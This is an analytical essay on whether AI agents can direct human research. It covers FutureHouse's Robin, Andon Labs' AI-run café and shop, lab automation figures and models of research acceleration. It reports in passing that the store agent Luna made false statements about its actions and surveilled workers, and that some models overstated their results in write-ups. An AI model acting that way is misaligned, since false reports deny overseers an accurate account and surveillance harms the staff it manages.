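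Koehler and Sauermann read project documents, interviewed organisers, developers and participants, and joined some projects themselves. Their work is good evidence that algorithms can do more for a research project than hand out tasks. It is much less clear whether algorithms do this better than people, because the researchers looked for projects that already used algorithmic management and could easily have missed any that tried it and gave up. According to an article in Times Higher Education, they studied over 60 projects, but a larger sample chosen the same way would have the same problem.

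Koehler and Sauermann also found that projects with algorithmic management were often larger than others. The algorithms may have let them grow, but it is just as plausible that large projects need algorithms more, or that a popular platform supplies both the volunteers and the software. According to INGENIO's *Crowds and machines*, the summary of a talk on the research, they chose crowd science because it pushes human managers to their limits. An algorithm that helps coordinate 10,000 strangers might add very little to a team of eight in the same room.

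Sauermann expects algorithms to take over the more mundane parts of management and human leaders to spend more time finding valuable research targets, raising money and building a good culture. In AI research, this would be a modest form of AI direction, because people would still choose what to study.

### Robin and the laboratory

AI did take part in that choice at FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation that aims to automate scientific discovery. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that proposes experiments for people to run, analyses the results and then proposes more. They asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

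Robin first reviewed 151 papers and suggested ten disease mechanisms to investigate. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top proposal was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and Robin proposed a laboratory test of how well a drug did this. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it listed 30 existing drugs and ranked them in the same way. People tested the top five and returned the data. Robin analysed the data, picked out one compound, and recommended a follow-up experiment on how it changed gene activity in the cells. People ran that experiment too. Robin then proposed more drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

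*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small team went from the idea for Robin to a submitted paper in two and a half months. By the time *Nature* published the work in May 2026, the team had also run tests on cells taken from human eyes. According to the announcement, people carried out the physical experiments, but the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven".

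People decided more than this suggests. They chose the disease, how many drugs to test in each round, and when a candidate was good enough to end the search. They took doses from the literature. Robin recommended a material for the cells to clear, but people used fluorescent beads instead because they were available. Robin's outlines of experiments were not detailed enough for a technician to follow, so people had to fill in the steps, and the data analysis relied heavily on instructions written by experts. Robin nearly always used its tools in the same order, so Ghareeb and colleagues fixed that order in a script. Robin never had to reorganise a week's work after a machine broke down.

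Robin's analysis of the main result found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. An AI manager that overestimates an effect could keep people working on a weak lead. The researchers also compared Robin's ranking of drugs with experts' preferences. On average, 7.25 of the AI judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. When given the same pair twice, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. But the judge's instructions were derived from experts' choices. The agreement shows that a model can copy expert preferences fairly consistently, which is useful, but the experts could still be wrong.

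The drug still needs preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026). The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that FutureHouse did not regard the discovery as a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by a Go-playing AI. No human-led team searched for a treatment with the same staff and equipment, so nobody can say how much time Robin saved. Zhu and Cai note that one completed demonstration shows that something can work but is little evidence of how often it will.

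### Agents that hire and manage staff

Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up in San Francisco, has tried leaving AI agents in charge of businesses for longer. In April 2026 it opened a Stockholm café managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona had $21,000 and was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details. It messaged instructions to the baristas on Slack.

Mona set the business up well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised jobs and opened accounts with wholesalers. According to Fortune (2026), the lead agent at the café also screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made job offers on its own.

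It was much worse at the café's day-to-day running. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that none of the dishes used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that older orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. By the middle of May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Some of the spending went on opening the café, so a few weeks of accounts are too little to judge whether it would have become profitable.

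The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, also opened in April, managed by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired staff, but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done, monitored employees and tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan because of a system error.

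In August the shop fired its first employee. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, presented the case in TIME as an early glimpse of life with an AI boss. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna had repeatedly warned the worker, but the request to check the attendance records against the policy came from Andon Labs. Luna first suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that people then reviewed the decision and carried it out, and notes that AI agents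 have difficulty acting without direct prompts.

So Luna had less control than the headlines imply. Fortune reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. This protects them from some of Luna's mistakes, but it also makes the shop an easier test than an ordinary business. Andon Labs benefits from the attention too, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up. ynet's *לראשונה* (2026), an Israeli report, says that other workers at the shop found having an AI boss sickening.

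Both agents did fairly well at tasks with a clear end, such as getting a permit or filling a vacancy. They did badly when they had to remember events over several weeks and act without a reminder. Better memory may fix much of this, and developers have good commercial reasons to work on it. For now, these failures are a particular concern in an AI research manager, which would have to remember why the team abandoned an idea in March and notice in June that somebody has restarted it.

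### From photographs to AI research

The labelling result probably applies best to AI research tasks that are short, numerous and easy to mark. Suppose an AI system is checking 5,000 answers from a new model and can send 200 of them to a researcher. If it can tell which of its own marks are unreliable, sending those answers will make better use of the researcher's time than sending a random sample. The researcher may be worse at making that choice, even with long experience. Fügener and colleagues cite earlier work in which training barely improved people's judgement of what they knew.

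It is much less clear that an AI system could assign whole projects this way. The image classifier had been trained on a very large set of labelled pictures, so its confidence could be checked against known labels. Hemmer's model also had records of how people had labelled the same photographs. No company has hundreds of records of its researchers attempting the same three-month project. An AI manager would have to guess who would do the project well from a few past projects, most of them different, and it might be months before anyone could tell whether the guess was right.

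Robin is a closer comparison. Like drug screening, AI research includes many experiments with numerical results, and testing a training-data filter may take only days. An AI system that proposed good filters and had people test them could speed up that work. But the people in the Robin project mostly did physical work that the AI could not do, whereas much of the equivalent work in AI research is coding, which AI agents can do themselves. The people who remain would spend more of their time deciding whether a question is worth asking or a surprising result is real. We can learn little from Robin's results about whether AI can direct that work, especially since agents in the experiment that Salvaggio cites continued research that had plainly failed.

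The shop and café may be a better guide to how well AI systems direct people outside research, because building a data centre or introducing software in a hospital also involves schedules, supplies and staff who turn up late. Mistakes in that work could be far more serious than mistakes in a shop or café.

A randomised trial inside an AI company could test AI direction of research much more directly. The company would list projects expected to take a few weeks each, then randomly assign each one to a human manager, an AI manager with full authority over the team's work, or a human manager who could see and change the AI's plan. The third group would separate the effect of AI direction from that of AI advice. All three groups would need equally experienced researchers, the same AI coding agents and the same computing budget. Otherwise the trial might measure the effect of automation instead.

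The main outcome could be the time a team took to produce a result that another team could reproduce, and projects that never produced one would count as failures. Reviewers who did not know who had managed each project would judge whether the result was worth having. The company should also record how long each manager took to stop a project that was going nowhere, because a good manager may save the most time by stopping such projects early. Choosing the projects in advance would leave out a research manager's biggest decision, which questions to study. A second trial would therefore have to let each manager choose questions within a broad area and track the results for a year or more.

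Even the first trial would need about 189 projects, 63 in each of three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in the time a project takes. This is a standard calculation, which assumes that project times typically vary by half the average. A large AI company could probably manage that many projects, but it would have to let an AI system it did not yet trust run 63 of them.

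## How much of AI research AI systems direct today

Without a trial of that kind, the best evidence on how much AI systems direct research comes from what AI companies publish about their own work. In late 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI still appear to set nearly all the research tasks, while AI agents carry out a large and fast-growing share of them. Both companies have published figures for that share, but not for how often an AI system tells a researcher what to do.

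### Anthropic's 26%

In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development at Anthropic, up from about 1% five months earlier. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Alan Chan et al., September 2026) treats the figure as evidence that AI is rapidly automating its own development, and describes the 26% as work that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as a measure of how much of the work AI performs.

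The scale behind it comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Economists use the O\*NET database to break American jobs down into tasks, and Epoch AI wanted a similar list for AI companies. Its first version has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Each task is rated from 0 to 5.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
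|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the driving and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
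| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic's 26% figure refers to work at level 4. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work in August and did none of it fully autonomously.

Here, "leads" means that Claude runs the task, not that it manages people. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had a decision to make, but Claude had not assigned them work as a manager would.

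The total would also rise only slightly at first if AI systems began directing research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic weights each task by the human working time it takes. Deciding what to study takes far less time than building and running the experiments. If those decisions took 5% of a team's hours, handing all of them to an AI system would add at most five percentage points to the total. Better coding agents could double the total while people still made all of those decisions.

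Separate ratings for each category would be much more useful. A high rating for deciding but low ratings for building and running would suggest that AI was choosing work for people to carry out. If only building and running were rated high, that would suggest the usual arrangement, where people choose the work and agents do it.

The ratings come partly from Claude, so any bias in its ratings of its own contribution affects the result. Epoch AI also calls its rubric quite subjective. But a rise from 1% to 26% is probably too large for rating errors to explain, unless Anthropic changed how it rated the work.

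### What OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) instead measures how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates that agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated over the year, and such a change can raise the overall success rate by itself. For example, if a team split its requests evenly between these two kinds of work, its agents would succeed 52% of the time. If it kept more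 of the serving code for itself, so that three-quarters of its requests were for monitoring, success would rise to about 66% with no improvement in the agents. Some of the rise from 23% to 46% may have come from this kind of change. Stronger models probably account for some of it too, but the published figures don't separate the two effects.

Spending also indicates how much work researchers hand over to AI. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October the median was $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This question was about automation, because respondents were weighing agents against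 colleagues who would otherwise do the work.

All of these figures cover tasks that a researcher chose to delegate. A 100% success rate would mean that agents reliably did what researchers asked, but it would not show whether agents had any good ideas about what to work on. Google DeepMind's published figure, that 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, likewise measures how much help agents need with work that people want done.

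### Who sets the priorities

OpenAI states in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that its staff still choose the research agenda, pick which ideas and findings to follow up, and have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. The company claims to have built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

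OpenAI's usage data fit that account. The company sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories and found growth in all of them between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But token counts are a poor measure of influence, because a program can run to thousands of lines, while advice to abandon a project may take one sentence and change what ten people do for two months. OpenAI's direct statement is better evidence, although the company has an interest in assuring the public that people are in charge.

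Little is public about AI systems choosing experiments or setting priorities for researchers at an AI company, and there is no clear case on record of one doing so with a manager's authority. A few reports come close. In one, OpenAI staff told interviewers that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so people may have spent weeks of work and a great deal of computing power following up those insights. But they could presumably have ignored them, which makes Codex an adviser rather than a manager. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, interviewees credited people with the ideas they were asked about.

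Researchers also ask agents for help with technical problems more often than they used to. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. A researcher who changes a setting because an agent recommended it is in a sense following an instruction, but the researcher chose to ask the agent and could ask someone else.

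AI already influences the choice of topic in academic science, at the scientist's request. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The study did not cover staff at AI companies, but they have at least as much access to good models and may well do the same.

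AI direction could also arrive without anybody deciding to introduce it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce, so staff now spend time building tools to see what the agents are doing. Agents also join Slack conversations and schedule meetings.

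An AI system that chooses which results a busy researcher sees first partly determines how the researcher spends the day, even if the researcher is formally its supervisor. A system that selected twelve results out of several hundred each morning could have a large effect on which projects survived. Wilmers and colleagues do not report that this has happened, and the monitoring tools they describe are meant to give employees more control. But AI direction of research seems more likely to begin this way than with the appointment of an AI research director, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

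The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that none exist because, as Toner and colleagues point out, public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. One proposal in the GovAI paper would help directly by having governments require AI companies to report whether and how they use AI systems in high-stakes research decisions. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so the idea has some support inside the companies that would have to comply.

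### Research judgement

A person who directs research has to know which question deserves a month of other people's time, which result to distrust and when to stop. Researchers have long expected this part of the job to be hard to automate. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed AI researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, because models struggled with reasoning, novelty and reliability. Two years later, agents have advanced furthest in engineering, as those researchers expected, but the evidence on judgement is more mixed than the interviews might suggest.

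The most favourable result comes from an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher had. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This improvement is directly relevant to AI direction because choosing the next step is a large part of what a research manager does. But a person had already chosen the project and done the work leading up to the difficult moment, and such moments are not a random sample of research decisions. Picking a good next step within a project is also easier than realising that the whole project should end.

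Claude agents did even better in the Anthropic project on whether weak models can supervise strong ones. Using about 800 hours of combined agent time and $18,000 of computing, they closed 97% of the performance gap the project set out to close, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. But the agents had a scoring rubric, so they could try one idea after another and immediately see which scored best.

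Even with a clear score to improve, AI systems do not always match human researchers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their attempts are a weak test of invention.

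The 97% and the 15% are shares of different gaps, so they cannot be compared directly, but together they make it hard to give a single verdict on AI research ability. Agents may do very well where trying many small variations on known ideas leads to the answer, and badly where the answer needs an idea that nobody has written down. A human manager could give such agents only the first kind of problem, but an AI manager would have to recognise which kind it had before it could do the same.

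In November, Hong tested newer models on ordinary research tasks at Epoch AI, and several of their failures would matter in a manager. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A research manager who settled for the first workable plan could commit a team to it for weeks, and one who missed the key finding might send everybody to investigate the wrong thing. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An AI manager with that bias could reject a researcher's good proposal in favour of its own worse one. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the severity of the weaknesses varied by task.

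In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) that Salvaggio cites, agents tackled two research questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and researchers may be hard to please about questions they have spent months on. But the rejections are consistent with the November interviews, in which OpenAI staff complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. One researcher expected the human advantage to be temporary and had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

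### Poor researchers, useful assistants

The AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues that tests of autonomous research are weak evidence of how much AI speeds researchers up. An agent that fails alone may still save several days for a researcher who can discard its bad ideas and keep its code. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. Each of those tasks would count as a failure in a test of unaided work, even if the researcher had spent two minutes correcting the agent and saved most of a day.

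This is a good argument that AI already helps researchers a great deal. Claude Fable 5's 2% score does not show that Claude was of little use at Anthropic. AI could therefore be speeding up research well before any model passes a test of independent research.

But Paleka's argument doesn't apply when AI systems direct people, because the roles are reversed. A person who uses an agent as an assistant supplies the judgement that the agent lacks, whereas an AI system that directs people has to supply the judgement itself while they supply the labour. Failures to find a good idea or drop a bad one are then much more damaging, while engineering failures would matter less because the human team could fix them.

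The autonomous tests may still somewhat understate how well AI systems can manage people. A model working alone has nobody to point out a silly plan, which a human team would probably do. An AI manager that listened to its staff could therefore do better than the same model on its own. But the improvement depends on how free the staff are to overrule it, and the more often they need to, the less the system is directing them.

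### Could AI lead the research by mid-2027?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated recent trends and concluded that AI could lead research inside AI companies by mid-2027. Such forecasts depend heavily on the curve chosen. On Anthropic's measure, a straight line from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August rises five points a month and would reach 50% in January 2027 and 90% in September 2027.

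Many technologies spread along an S-shaped curve instead. In the standard version, the ratio of AI-led work to the rest grows at a constant rate. At Anthropic this ratio went from 1:99 to 26:74 in five months, doubling about once a month. At that rate Claude would have led half the work by around the start of October 2026, and would lead 90% in January 2027. Mid-2027 lies between the two dates for 90%. The Rundown AI puts the starting point, under 1%, in February rather than March. The extra month would make either curve about a sixth slower.

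Both curves rest on the assumption that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work already handed over. But according to OpenAI, as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. The extrapolation also depends on the ratings meaning the same thing from month to month and on companies continuing at full speed. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down. Six months of data from one company isn't enough to test these assumptions, so mid-2027 is better treated as possible on recent trends than as likely.

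Even if Claude led all the work, it would not be directing people, because at level 4 a person still makes the request and approves the outcome. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision, which it hopes to achieve by March 2028.

AI systems will commonly direct people in AI research only if they get good at choosing the work while people still do much of it. So far, agents have taken over coding and monitoring first, and their judgement has improved later. If that continues, other agents may already be doing most of the work that could have been assigned to people by the time AI systems are good enough to direct research.

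## How far a gain in research labour shortens the interval

Suppose AI systems managed research well enough to double what an AI company's staff achieved, while people still did much of the work. The interval between advances would shrink by much less than half, because research also depends on chips, and on training runs and tests that take about as long however good the management is. How much the interval would shrink depends on a few quantities that researchers have begun to estimate. They have mostly studied automation, but the same arithmetic applies when AI systems direct people, because it starts from a gain in research labour, whatever the cause.

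### One cycle on a calendar

A hypothetical company takes 26 weeks to produce each new model. Training takes 8 weeks. Staff spend another 8 weeks waiting for experiments, 6 making decisions and coordinating their work, and 4 evaluating the model. These durations are invented for the example.

If AI direction halved the time for decisions and coordination, the cycle would take 23 weeks, about 12% less. If it removed that time altogether, which no real manager could do, the cycle would still take 20 weeks. The longer the other steps take, the smaller the share of the cycle a good manager can save. According to the GovAI paper, training runs can now last three months or more. With 13 weeks of training instead of 8, the imaginary cycle would take 31 weeks, and halving the human time would shorten it by less than 10%.

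A good manager might also save time elsewhere by cancelling experiments that were not worth running, which would shorten the queue for the rest. If waiting fell from 8 weeks to 6 and human time from 6 to 3, the cycle would take 21 weeks. Better choices could also make each new model a bigger improvement on the last. If a 23-week cycle delivered 20% more progress than before, the company would make the old amount of progress in about 19 weeks, less than the 20-week minimum for the cycle itself.

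Companies can also run experiments for the next model while the current one trains, so the interval between models is shorter than the total time its steps take. Researchers therefore usually estimate how much progress a company gets from a given amount of labour and computing power, rather than adding up the time for each step.

### Labour and experiment compute

Economists call a formula of this kind a production function. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests a simple one for AI research in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

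software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Software progress means gains in capability that come from better methods rather than more training compute. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Greenblatt defines the gain in labour as how much faster everybody at the company would have to work without AI to achieve what they now achieve with it. The exponents on labour (0.55) and experiment compute (0.45) add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of software progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies the rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

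AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from training models with more computing power, which does not grow faster when researchers have a better manager. If software accounts for half of all progress, doubling labour speeds up software progress 1.46 times and overall progress about 1.23 times (0.5 × 1.46 + 0.5). An advance that used to take six months then takes 4.9 months. A tenfold gain in labour speeds up software progress 3.55 times and overall progress 2.27 times, so the same advance takes 2.6 months.

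One half is a round number for software's share of progress. Greenblatt thinks the share is about two-thirds, which would make the intervals 4.6 and 2.2 months. Estimates that MacAskill and Moorhouse collected in 2025 give a slightly lower share. Training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given result about threefold. Improvements after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, added perhaps another threefold gain. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, software made up 59% of this growth, or 42% without the improvements after training.

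The exponents are also uncertain. Greenblatt finds it somewhat plausible that the exponent on labour is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. If software accounts for half of progress, doubling labour would shorten a six-month interval to between 4.6 and 5.4 months. The range for a tenfold gain is wider, from 2.0 to 4.0 months.

A tenfold gain from AI direction alone is hard to imagine. If people work no faster than before and get no better at their jobs, a director can double their output only if half their time is now spent waiting or on work that leads nowhere. For a tenfold gain, that share would have to be nine-tenths. Guidance could also make people better at the work, but probably not by enough to make up the difference. Many research ideas fail, so a doubling is conceivable, though no manager could identify all the failures in advance and some of them teach researchers something. The 4.9-month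 figure is therefore a better guide to the effect of AI direction, and the 2.6-month figure is more relevant to automation.

The formula may understate the effect of a good AI manager. Suppose half of a company's experiments are not worth running, and the manager can tell which ones. Cancelling them frees chips as well as people, so it acts like a doubling of both inputs. Software progress then doubles, overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast, and the six-month interval shrinks to four months. More coding agents, by contrast, would mostly add experiments to the queue for the same chips. The manager's advantage depends on judging in advance which experiments will be useful, and AI systems have so far been unreliable at that.

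### If labour cannot replace computing power

In Greenblatt's formula, more labour can always make up for a lack of experiment compute. This is partly realistic, because researchers with few chips can design smaller experiments and study the results more carefully. But they may eventually run out of results to study. Linch (2026) similarly argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the Manhattan Project's physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built an atomic bomb in half the time.

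Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It equals 1 in Greenblatt's formula, and a lower value means that replacement is harder. A more general formula allows for any value other than 1:

software progress ∝ (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × experiment compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how long an advance that used to take six months would take if software accounts for half of progress and experiment compute stays the same. The two lower elasticities are illustrations, not estimates.

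| Elasticity of substitution | Labour doubles | Labour rises tenfold | Labour is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 4.9 months | 2.6 months | Approaches zero |
| 0.5 | 5.0 months | 4.0 months | 3.7 months |
| 0.25 | 5.3 months | 5.2 months | 5.2 months |

When labour doubles, the interval differs by less than half a month across the elasticities. The elasticity matters far more for very large gains in labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, a company with unlimited labour would still need 3.7 months, and at 0.25 the first doubling gives nearly all the benefit.

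Nobody has a good estimate of the figure. Greenblatt thinks the relationship is closer to the first row than to one with a hard limit, at least for gains of less than about thirtyfold. The GovAI paper calls the evidence mixed and says that much depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If methods that work in small models often fail in large ones, researchers have to test them at close to full size, and chips become the main constraint. If small tests are a reliable guide, skilled researchers can make a lot of progress with few chips.

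Some evidence suggests that large tests are needed. According to Epoch AI, much of the measured gain in software efficiency may come from a few changes that have more effect in larger training runs. Researchers who experimented only on small models could easily miss these changes, however well an AI system organised their work.

### Working back from a doubling of progress

The calculation can also be reversed to estimate the gain in labour behind a speed-up in progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, starts from METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. She then asks how much AI must have sped up the company's researchers if AI was the cause (Cotra 2026).

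Training compute contributes part of overall progress, so software progress must have more than doubled. Cotra estimates that it rose perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which gives each an exponent of one half. Labour must therefore have risen by the square of that increase, or 4 to 9 times. Greenblatt's exponents give similar results. If software accounts for half of progress, doubling the overall pace requires 3 times the software progress and about 7.4 times the labour. If software accounts for two-thirds, it requires about 5.3 times the labour.

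That is the gain needed at the start, but faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so a company needs larger and larger gains in labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary gain may have reached about tenfold after several months, though she considers a much larger or smaller gain plausible. She means that each researcher gets as much done in a day as they used to in ten. That is usually more than a company would get by replacing each researcher with a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

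The estimate would be lower if experiment compute had also grown faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI makes researchers faster, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because otherwise they cannot test their extra ideas. If Anthropic had doubled its experiment compute relative to the earlier trend, tripling software progress would require about 4.2 times the labour under Greenblatt's formula, instead of 7.4 times.

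Cotra's calculation also depends on labour being able to replace computing power fairly easily. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were 0.5, even unlimited labour would speed up software progress by a factor of only 2.2, so AI could not have doubled overall progress through labour alone.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But people often misjudge how much AI helps them. In an analysis of productivity at Anthropic, Kwa (2026) recalls an earlier METR experiment that randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Part of the reason was their inexperience with AI. Anthropic's staff don't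 have that problem, so they may not make the same error.

Somebody who claims to be "12 times as productive" might mean that this week's work would have taken 12 weeks without AI. But AI makes many tasks so quick that people do things they would never have done by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws a diagram of all the dependencies in a project, and a complete repeat of a statistical analysis for one small check. If such a task takes an hour with AI and would have taken a week without it, the apparent gain is about fortyfold, even though the result may be worth very little.

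Other estimates from 2026 differ widely. In March, the median answer in Anthropic's staff survey was fourfold. In April, Greenblatt guessed that the true gain in labour was about 1.55-fold and complained that Anthropic had not explained what its survey asked. He may have been too cautious, since according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had expected overall progress to speed up only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, well below METR's estimate.

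In July, Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by using the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produced, which had risen eightfold. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI gave them no help with anything else. In the simplest model, the gain in labour is 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Kwa's central estimate was around 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. He also warned that AI may write longer programs to do the same job.

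By November the models were better, and the gain had probably grown. But estimates made within a few months of each other range from 1.55 to 4, so the 12-fold figure adds only modest support to Cotra's. It also describes people who use AI as an assistant, so it is not evidence that anyone would become 12 times as productive by following an AI system's instructions.

### A head start or a loop

Greenblatt's formula gives the pace of progress just after labour increases. It leaves out diminishing returns. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each one tends to take more work than the last. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions one easy improvement, removing duplicated text from training data. A company that has already done this has to look for something harder.

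An invented example shows how diminishing returns affect a single rise in productivity. Suppose each advance takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, while a company's staff and computing power together grow by half every six months. This growth exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so the company makes one advance every six months. If AI direction then doubles research labour once, the pace rises to 1.23 times its previous level.

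The next advance takes 4.9 months. The one after it is 1.5 times as hard, as usual, but the company has had only 4.9 months to add staff and chips instead of six, so that advance takes 5.3 months. The next three take 5.5, 5.7 and 5.8 months. The interval eventually returns to six months, and the company ends up about three months ahead of where it would have been without the gain. A tenfold gain would shorten the first interval to 2.6 months and leave the company about a year ahead.

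A one-off gain therefore reduces the time governments have by a fixed amount. They might lose three months or a year, but they would not lose more with each generation of AI.

The AI director might also improve with each advance. If good direction can at most triple what researchers achieve, and each new model closes half of the remaining gap to that limit, research labour rises to 2 times its original level, then 2.5, then 2.75. The next two advances take 4.9 months each, because the better director makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Later improvements in direction are smaller, so the three advances after that take 5.1, 5.3 and 5.5 months. The company's eventual lead is about five months instead of three.

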